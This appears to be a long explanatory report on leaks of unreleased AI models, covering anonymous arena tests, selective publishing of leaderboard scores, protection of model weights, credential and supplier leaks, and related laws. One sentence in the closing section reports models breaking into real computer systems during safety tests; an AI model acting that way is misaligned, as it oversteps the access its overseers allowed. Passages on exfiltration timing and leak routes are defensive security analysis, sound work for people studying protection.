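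Google had shown eight months earlier how much attention a codename can attract. In late July 2025 it needed a name for its upcoming image model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, to use in an anonymous test on LMArena, as Arena was then called. According to Google's own account, *How Nano Banana got its name* (Marini, 2026), a product manager messaged a colleague, Naina Raisinghani, at 2:30 in the morning because the submission was due. Raisinghani combined two of her nicknames and suggested "Nano Banana", which the product manager agreed was "completely nonsensical".

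The model went into the arena in early August. Visitors were impressed that it could edit a photograph while keeping the person recognisable, and then its banana-themed name caught their attention. After a few weeks of speculation about who had made it, Google employees hinted on X that the model was Google's by posting a banana emoji and a picture of a banana taped to a wall. Google kept the name after the launch and put banana symbols in its apps.

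Google did not plan the "Nano Banana" joke, but it made good use of it. Google's account of its own success deserves some caution, though it would be odd for a marketing department to hide a planned campaign that had worked. The Decoder's *Google's "Nano Banana" owes its odd name to a project manager*, citing the Wall Street Journal, differs from Google's account only in that Raisinghani had nobody to consult. In both accounts, the name was a last-minute choice.

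Gemini's monthly users rose from 450 million in July to 650 million in October, according to Fortune. The anonymous test can't account for all of that growth. About two months of that period came after the launch, when people could use the finished product, and Raisinghani attributes much of the model's success to its availability in every country from the first day. Nobody has separated the effect of the early publicity from that of a good free product.

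OpenAI was under competitive pressure by the end of the year. Google released a stronger version, Nano Banana Pro, on 20 November. Shortly after Thanksgiving, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a "code red" memo that called for eight weeks of work to improve ChatGPT. On 16 December the company released a new image model, which it said could make pictures up to four times as fast as the old one.

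Fewer than 20 days passed between Thanksgiving and that release, which is very little time to train, tune and test an image model. OpenAI almost certainly had the model well under way before the memo, so Google's success probably did not cause the project, though it may have changed the release date or staffing. OpenAI was also responding to products Google had already launched. An anonymous test gives rivals only a few weeks of extra warning, which is enough time to bring forward an announcement but not to build a new model.

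### What a codename adds

Dao Insights' *HappyHorse 1.0* argues that anonymity let Alibaba measure its model without "brand bias" and take the credit afterwards. But in a blind arena, the votes would have been equally unbiased if the model had been entered as "Alibaba".

A codename mainly protects the company after the vote, if its model ranks poorly. If HappyHorse had come twentieth, few people would have cared who made it, and Alibaba could have withdrawn it without embarrassment. A codename also keeps voters and journalists from judging an unfinished version as the company's new product.

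The second benefit is help in choosing between versions. Near the end of development, a company often has several candidates that do well at different things, and its own tests may not show which one people will prefer. Arena tells visitors that companies have always made such comparisons in private and that the site lets the public influence which version goes forward. Arena also gives developers some of the conversations from their tests, which they can use to improve their models.

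Publicity is the third benefit, but a company can't count on it. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside more than 400 public ones. Only a handful of the anonymous tests became famous, so developers must have other reasons to keep running them.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Being able to choose between versions can also distort a ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues examined this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, LMArena's ranking of text models. They combined records of two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 to find unreleased models.

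"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on the Chatbot Arena rankings, identified 27 model versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4, and 10 from Google. It found another 16 from Meta in a separate ranking for models that can read images. It found none from university labs. Developers did not have to publish the scores of the versions they dropped.

Suppose a company tests N versions, and version k receives the measured score β̂_k (beta). If all the versions are equally good and the company publishes only the highest score, then on average

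$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\beta_k\big]$$

E stands for the average over many repetitions. Every measured score includes some luck, so the highest score tends to be the one luck raised most. If 95 percent of scores fall within about 20 points of the true value, the highest score will on average be 6 points too high among two identical versions, 15 points too high among ten, and about 20 points too high among 27.

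Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting the same version of a model called Aya Vision 8B twice without telling the operators. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. A 17-point gap means winning only 52 percent of comparisons under the Elo formula, but the models' scores were so close together that it separated the two copies by several places. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

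LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so their difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company allowed to choose between scores can benefit from noise.

The operators had a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated many private tests, but their paper reports the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that these figures depended on how much the simulated versions differed in quality, which the researchers had chosen. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. With an 11-point advantage, a model would win 51.6 percent of comparisons with an otherwise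 equal model.

Errors due to luck also shrink as new votes arrive. If a score based on 3,000 votes is 11 points too high by chance, another 3,000 votes on the published model should roughly halve the error when the site combines them. More votes will not remove a lead that exists because voters really prefer one version to another. LMArena considers selecting for such preferences a benefit, since helping developers find the version people prefer is one purpose of the site. Singh and colleagues worry that companies will find the version that suits Arena's voters, which may not be the best one for other uses.

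The model a company enters in an anonymous test can differ from the one it releases. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to an LMArena statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also added the version that people could download and changed its rules.

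More private tests also bring in more data. When Singh and colleagues went from one test version to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent. This increased the model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote.

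The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues called private testing of many versions an undisclosed privilege for a few large companies. LMArena said its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since LMArena was defending its own ranking and most of the researchers worked for Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere had entered its own models. LMArena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

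Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and to allow perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal, but if a model was first tested anonymously, it now labels the score preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. This deals with lucky scores, but companies can still choose the version that best suits the voters.

The study covered text models, so it does not show how many versions image and video developers test, or how much they gain from it. Picking the highest score from several versions has the same statistical effect for image models, however. OpenAI entered three tape models and three Aurora models under visible codenames, far fewer than Meta's 27, though it may have tested others that nobody noticed.

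Luck of this kind is unlikely to explain HappyHorse's position, because its 82-point lead was several times larger than LMArena's estimate for 50 tests. Alibaba could still have tuned the model to the kind of clip that Artificial Analysis shows its voters, which is impossible to tell from the ranking alone.

### Why do people see so many models early?

People sometimes treat frequent early sightings as proof that companies leak on purpose. Haste is another possible cause, as is a growing number of people looking. It helps to break the number of sightings into parts:

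$$\text{sightings} = \text{launches} \times \text{traces per launch} \times \text{share of traces reported}$$

Sightings of unreleased models can increase even if companies become no more careless and no keener on publicity. Suppose companies launch 10 models, each leaves four traces that outsiders could notice, such as a codename or a line of text in an app, and people report a quarter of these traces. That makes 10 sightings. If the number of launches doubles and people report half of the traces, there will be 40 sightings.

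Each explanation predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate marketing | Companies plan the exposure before it happens | Launch plans and messages dated before the sighting |
| Haste under rivalry | Mistakes per launch increase when a competitor releases something | Companies' records of mistakes, compared with rivals' release dates |
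| More people watching | Old apps and model lists contain as many traces as new ones, but fewer people reported them | A search of archived files for names that nobody noticed at the time |

The evidence that anonymous tests are marketing is strongest for what companies do after a model has attracted attention. Google teased Nano Banana, OpenAI's engineers talked about the tape models at the launch, and Alibaba's X account told people to "stay tuned". Wallstreetcn noted that the makers of successful anonymous models usually come forward within a week. This shows that companies exploit publicity, but not that they arranged the tests to get it. Google chose the name Nano Banana in a hurry. Alibaba had neither a website nor an API ready when interest in HappyHorse was greatest, and strangers put up websites instead.

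Rushed engineers may have exposed the Omni card in Gemini and the Aurora names in OpenAI's list by mistake. Haste is plausible because OpenAI released four major image models or updates in less than 11 months, and the "code red" memo shows that it felt pressure from Google. But neither company is known to have confirmed a mistake, and more launches would lead to more sightings of unreleased models even if each team were as careful as before.

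There is better evidence that more people are watching for unreleased models, including automatic alerts on model lists and the hours one person spent waiting for a single Aurora model. Anonymous tests have also become routine, so there is plenty for these people to find. These two changes could account for most of the increase even if no company intended to leak or made more mistakes. They would not explain who published a particular trace, or why.

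More than one of these explanations may apply to a single case. An engineer could accidentally expose a name while hurrying to match a rival, an automatic alert could spot it within minutes, and the marketing team could welcome the attention. Outsiders seldom see the internal messages that would show which explanations apply, although lawsuits sometimes reveal them, as the Getty case did with Stability's chats. Anyone with a collection of old app files could do the archive search now.

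## What do leaks show about security, and what would prevent them?

A leak is mainly evidence about the system it came through, because a company can accidentally reveal an unreleased model's name on its website while keeping the weights safe, or lose the weights before anyone has heard a rumour about the model. The table lists the main cases, the control that failed in each, and one that would have helped. It leaves out anonymous tests because developers chose to show those models.

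| Case | Control that failed | Control that would help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 (confirmed weight leak) | Protection of the company's private systems | Few copies, no downloads and two-person approval | Slower research |
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 (confirmed weight leak), and SDXL 0.9, 2023 (reported weight leak) | Recipients' promises not to share | Hosted access, or a marked copy for each recipient | Researchers cannot freely retrain a hosted model |
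| Sora, 2024 (confirmed access leak) | A credential that strangers could use through a web page | Personal credentials with a daily limit | Interruptions for heavy users |
| Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic text model, 2026 (confirmed access leak) | A supplier platform with a flaw that exposed an API key | Partner agreements backed by technical limits | Fewer partners and slower projects |
| "Powered by Omni", 2026 (undetermined) | If it was an accident, the switch that hid the feature | A public build without the feature | Two builds to test |
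| Aurora names in OpenAI's API list, 2026 (undetermined) | If it was an accident, the check on what the list shows | An approved list of public names | Delays at launch |
| Anthropic's draft files, 2026 (confirmed information leak) | A website system that made uploads public by default | Private uploads and a check before publishing | Extra work for every page |

### Making weights hard to copy

A developer can protect a model's weights by keeping few copies and letting nobody download them. Staff can instead send prompts or training instructions to a small program on the server, which returns results but never the weights. If moving the weights requires a second person's approval, one stolen password or one dishonest employee is not enough to steal them. Anthropic's report on its safeguards for advanced text models lists two-party authorisation and limits on how fast data can leave its network.

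Speed limits help because weights are large. Copying a file of S gigabytes over a connection that carries r megabits a second takes

$$t = \frac{8{,}000\,S}{r}\ \text{seconds}$$

In its report on securing model weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) assumed that the leading text models take up terabytes. At 1 megabit a second, a 2-terabyte model would take about 185 days to copy, which would give a security team a good chance of noticing. SDXL's 3.5 billion weights take up about 7 gigabytes at two bytes each, so copying them at the same speed would take less than 16 hours.

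Image and video services also send out a lot of data in normal use. Stability's testers were making 1.7 million images a day in August 2022. If each file was 1 megabyte, that was 1.7 terabytes a day, or more than 240 times the size of SDXL. A limit on outgoing data high enough to allow that traffic would not stop someone from stealing the weights. The developer would also have to make sure that the servers holding the weights could send out only finished pictures.

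Experts whom RAND consulted disagreed about these limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they would seriously hamper legitimate work without stopping thieves. The sceptics' case is stronger for small image models than for huge text models.

Stricter isolation could interfere with training. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the most sensitive weights in isolated enclaves, each inside a single building. Staff would have to carry any large data transfer between enclaves on encrypted drives. The draft acknowledges that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

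None of this helps if the developer hands out the file, as Stability did with its research releases. It could have given researchers hosted access instead, but they would have had less freedom to retrain the model or inspect its weights. A developer can also make tiny changes to each recipient's copy in a different secret pattern. If a copy appears on a torrent site, the pattern shows whose it was. This discourages sharing but cannot stop it, and merging or retraining the model may make the pattern harder to detect.

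### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker each should withstand. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
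|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | Multifactor login and access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own staff | Access to weights only through restricted software, and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on output built into hardware, and four independent layers |
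| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated storage, and eight independent layers |

Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker at the top security level, SL5, as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

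A company with excellent protection in one area can still lose its weights through another, for example if it encrypts its main server but a researcher keeps an unprotected copy elsewhere. Security level SL2 does not cover dishonest staff, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. To address this risk, a company has to reduce the number of people who can access the weights. Some experts wanted a limit of a few dozen people at most, while others thought this was unnecessary or impractical.

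The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore informed judgements, and nobody has shown by experiment that a given set of controls will protect a company from a given attacker.

RAND wrote about leading language models and similar systems that handle several kinds of media, so its advice fits a specialised image company only loosely. A company that plans to publish its weights next week has little reason to pay for SL4. NovelAI's owner had reason to want SL3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. But nobody has publicly explained how the intruder got in, so it is impossible to say which level would have been enough.

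### Where developers stand

Companies do not publish full details of their security, so outsiders have to estimate their levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after Anthropic's lapses in spring 2026, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3 and says some have begun to adopt SL4 measures. Anthropic, for example, limits outgoing data through its network, though SL4 calls for hardware to enforce the limit.

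The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and weights, gave a less favourable account, saying that some researchers at AI companies still kept weights on laptops. A company that allowed this would not meet even SL2. The two accounts may describe different companies or dates, and neither is an audit.

Security promises are also difficult to check. Anthropic has committed to being "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights of its more dangerous models, including attempts by corporate spies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that corporate spies must include those at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that Anthropic is probably not meeting the commitment. That claim is disputed, and the commitment's wording makes the dispute hard to settle. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises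 Anthropic for setting no measurable threshold for its security.

Anthropic reports mixed progress in its published safety roadmap. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments to measure how much they slowed people down, but had put off the physical security to match. It aims to complete a strong majority of its main security improvements by July 2027. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

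Less is known about companies that mainly make images and video. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that had published such policies by 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Stability, Midjourney, Runway, ByteDance and Alibaba are not on the list. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* still found no published safety framework from Alibaba Cloud. A company can protect its weights without publishing a policy, but outsiders then have almost nothing to judge its security by.

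### Limiting what a credential can do

The developer of a hosted model can give each tester a personal credential, limit how much that person can generate in a day and watch for unusual use. If the credential appears on a public website, the developer can cancel it without shutting out the other testers. RAND's SL3 includes limits on requests from any one credential.

A daily limit on each person's requests would have made the Sora protest much shorter, assuming the artists' page used one credential. The early users made 500,000 requests over nine months, or about six each per day. If OpenAI had allowed each person 30 per day, five times the average, the page would have reached the limit after about 25 minutes at its actual pace. Ten artists who pooled their credentials could have kept it going for the whole three hours.

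Some testers also need much more than the average. An artist finishing a film might make 200 clips in a day after making none for a month, and would have to ask for a higher limit. OpenAI would have needed staff to answer such requests. Tying a credential to one computer would add some protection, but a determined tester could still submit strangers' prompts from that computer. Personal credentials make sharing easier to trace and stop, but they don't address the grievances that lead testers to share.

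### When a supplier has access

In 2026, Anthropic confirmed that people had gained access through its suppliers to Mythos Preview, a text model it had released only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking capabilities. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which summarises the company's August risk report, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, then used models that were not part of their work.

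The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them. Anthropic learned of this confirmed access leak from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or reached customer data. Like OpenAI with Sora, Anthropic could end the leak quickly once it knew.

Bloomberg had reported a similar story that month. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), members of a private online group had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it, and proved it with screenshots and a live demonstration. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group guessed the model's web address. The two accounts may describe the same people, but The Next Web's summary of the risk report does not connect them.

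A partner agreement can name the people who may use a model, set minimum security standards, require the partner to report a breach within hours, and give the developer a right to inspect. These terms matter most before an incident, because they give the partner a reason to invest in security. But an agreement would not have fixed the flaw that exposed the key. The developer also has to limit a contractor's login to the models needed for the job.

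Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run certain pre-release models without cyber safeguards. Large firms can usually afford to comply with such rules, but a freelance film-maker or a small university group may not be able to, so a developer that applies the same terms to everyone will lose some of its most useful testers.

### Keeping unreleased features out of public view

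Most information leaks involve no intruder. "Powered by Omni" may have leaked because the app contained an unfinished feature hidden behind a switch. A developer can make separate builds for staff and the public, and leave unfinished features out of the public build so that nobody can find them by unpacking it.

In exchange, the company has to test both builds and can no longer turn the feature on for everyone at once. An easier compromise is to ship the feature with a meaningless label and send the real name from the server at launch. Neither method can hide a model from people in the company's trials.

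The best protection for public API lists and web pages is to keep everything private until somebody approves it. A program can check each update to an API list against a register of approved names and block any name that isn't on it. Another can open the company's website without logging in and report any drafts it finds. These checks are inexpensive, but they can delay urgent corrections, and people who see too many false alarms may start to approve everything.

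### Anthropic's exposed files

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed close to 3,000 files linked to its blog. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, the system it used to publish web pages made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private. Anyone who knew how to query the system could get the files without logging in.

Many of the files were old banners and logos. One was a draft announcement of an unreleased text model called Claude Mythos. The draft described the model as Anthropic's most powerful so far and warned about its hacking ability. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reports that the draft also used the name Capybara for what appears to be the same model. After Fortune contacted Anthropic, the company closed access to the files, blamed "human error"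 and confirmed that it was testing the model.

The Anthropic case was a confirmed information leak with effects similar to those of the image model cases. Anthropic said the files did not involve its core infrastructure or AI systems. The company had an interest in playing down the mistake, but its statement fits the known cause, since there is no reason to store a model's weights in a web publishing tool.

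Apple made a similar mistake in 2018, when a file on its website revealed the names of new iPhones hours before their launch. Nolan suggests that AI coding tools have made such mistakes easier to find, because they can write programs that search thousands of files for patterns.

A few days later, Anthropic accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging mistake, according to the AI-written summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms*. A final check of the package's contents could have caught the mistake. Two publishing errors within days suggest weak publishing controls, but they are still little evidence of how the company stores weights.

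### Why a codename says little about weights

Companies usually keep apps, websites and weights on different systems, run by different people. Many people need to know a new model's name before launch, including designers, translators and advertising staff, but almost none of them need its weights. A company can therefore protect its weights strictly even if it is careless with names. This may be a sensible approach, since a leaked name does it little harm.

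A leaked codename is weak evidence that a company protects its model weights badly. As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a company's protection is bad. Suppose also that badly protected companies leak a codename before 60 percent of their launches, and well-protected ones before 50 percent. By Bayes' rule, seeing a leaked codename would raise the observer's estimate only from 30 to 34 percent. Knowing that staff keep weights on laptops would justify a much larger change.

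An exposed name deserves more concern mainly because attackers can combine small pieces of information. According to Fortune (2026), the group that accessed Mythos Preview located the model partly by using leaked information about Anthropic's practices, which hackers had earlier obtained from the training company Mercor. A predictable naming scheme can therefore help an intruder find a model. The remedy is to require more than the model's address for access.

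### Which laws cover unreleased models?

The main legal duties to secure AI models apply to very large general-purpose models, so most specialised image and video models probably aren't covered. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to protect them adequately against cyberattack. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

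In the code's first commitment, which METR (2025) quotes, signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework. They must decide which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, and protect the weights throughout the model's life, even before launch. If somebody steals the weights, the signatory has five days to send the authorities a first report. The security commitment does not apply to models less capable than one people can already download.

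California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. The law applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that theft count even without such harm. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour deadline for reports.

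Both the EU and California use the amount of computation in training as a threshold. A common rule of thumb for estimating it is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where C is the number of calculations, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Alibaba's Wan team used 13.27 trillion tokens in the main training run of its image model. The table shows how many weights a model trained on that much data would need to reach each threshold.

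| Threshold | Calculations | Weights needed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 1.3 billion | Duties on documentation and copyright |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 126 billion | Duties on safety and security |
| California, frontier model | 10²⁶ | 1.3 trillion | Duties on safety and security, mostly for the largest companies |

A model of SDXL's size could easily exceed the lowest threshold, and the European Commission's guidelines treat models that turn text into images or video as potentially general-purpose. Few specialised image models are likely to come near the other two thresholds. California also requires a model to be "designed for generality of output", and a lawyer could argue that this excludes a model that only generates images.

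But an image generator built into a large general model could put the whole system over the threshold if its developer has to count all the computation that went into the general model. Companies rarely publish how much computation they used, so outsiders usually can't tell whether an unreleased image model is covered.

The laws also target harms other than those image models usually cause. California's definition of catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Thousands of sexual deepfakes would not normally qualify. A company could therefore lose the weights of a leading video model without breaching any duty under SB 53, even if the consequences were serious for the people depicted. These laws also do not treat the exposure of a codename as a security incident.

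### Suing over a leak

A developer can also sue under US or EU trade secret law, which protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Model weights can qualify. A US court can order a thief to stop using them, award damages and, in extreme cases, have copies seized without warning the holder. Copyright takedowns, which Anlatan used after the NovelAI breach, are quicker but work only against copies the owner can find.

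Trade-secret law works best against a known thief or a business that used the stolen model, and is much less useful against thousands of anonymous people with a torrent. A person who had no reason to know that a file was stolen may not be liable, and wide publication can end the secret's legal protection. The law also allows people to work out a secret by studying a product, so someone who identifies an anonymous model from its pictures has not stolen anything.

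Careless companies may also fail to meet the requirement for reasonable steps. Anthropic would have struggled to claim that its draft announcement was a protected secret while anyone could download the file from its website. A company that gives weights to hundreds of researchers needs written terms and some record of who received the weights, or a court may decide that it did not do enough to protect them.

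A contract is easier to enforce against a tester, because the developer only has to prove that the tester promised confidentiality and broke that promise. The contract can also set in advance what the tester would owe for a breach, though courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment. But a contract binds only the people who signed it, so OpenAI might have had a claim against the artists who shared Sora, but probably had none under those contracts against the visitors who used the page.

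Suing for damages is often a poor remedy as well. Few artists could pay for the loss of a model worth millions, and suing them would give their complaints more publicity. For most leaks of names or pictures, the legal fees would exceed the losses from the leak. The threat of a lawsuit probably still deters some people, particularly employees and established businesses.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

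The argument for tighter secrecy is that a company cannot undo the theft of a model's weights, and every tester, supplier and evaluator is another person who could make a mistake or accept a bribe. Outside testing can also go wrong without a leak. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real computer systems during safety tests because an outside evaluator's environment was wrongly connected to the internet (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

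Methods are even harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone can pass on a valuable technique in a short conversation or a few lines of code. It recommends dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the highest levels of security, this could mean isolated offices and limits on travel and remote work. Companies also have good reason to hide details of their defences, and Anthropic removes some from its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers.

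Supporters of outside scrutiny can cite Anthropic's record. An outside tip alerted the company to the misuse of its API key, and it closed its exposed website files after a journalist called. Its first risk report, in February 2026, overlooked the platforms that contractors used. Anthropic later found that some of its safety filters had been off on those platforms for 11 months. A company that relied only on its own staff could have missed these problems for longer.

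Security specialists generally see secrecy as compatible with outside scrutiny. RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2) already requires outside reviews and rewards for people who report flaws, and SL3 adds test attacks by an expert outside team. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not make companies protect their weights well enough. Somebody therefore has to check their security. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four ways to do so. They expected government standards with inspections and penalties to provide the most security but also to burden companies the most, and self-regulation to do the least of both.

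Voluntary reports are a partial substitute. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) praised Anthropic for revealing alarming facts it could have kept quiet, but noted that the trust overseeing the company had not asked for an outside review. Companies that disclose failures also look worse than those that hide them. If journalists and customers punish every admission, other developers will disclose less.

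Developers of image and video models can avoid much of the conflict between security and outside evaluation by giving evaluators access to a model's outputs but not its weights. An evaluator can test whether a model makes sexual pictures of real people by sending it prompts, without having the weights. Some tests require retraining the model, but the evaluator can run them on the developer's machines. The developer can keep its defences and methods secret and still let the evaluator publish the results. Independence remains a problem, because a developer that controls the machines can also limit what the evaluator sees. Anthropic is drafting a policy proposal on how governments could protect evaluators who work inside companies.

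Whistleblowing is harder to reconcile with secrecy, since only insiders may know that a dangerous model exists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources worried about the growing gap between AI's power and people's control over it. Strict confidentiality could have kept those worries from the public. But a company cannot let each employee decide which secrets to publish, because some will misjudge the danger or act on a grudge.

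The usual compromise is to protect people who report to a regulator or a responsible manager. SB 53 does this for employees who work on catastrophic risks, and US trade-secret law protects anyone who tells a government official or a lawyer in confidence about a suspected crime. Neither law would protect an artist who found while testing an image model that its filters did not work and posted the proof online. Company culture can also undermine whistleblower protection. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against one person.
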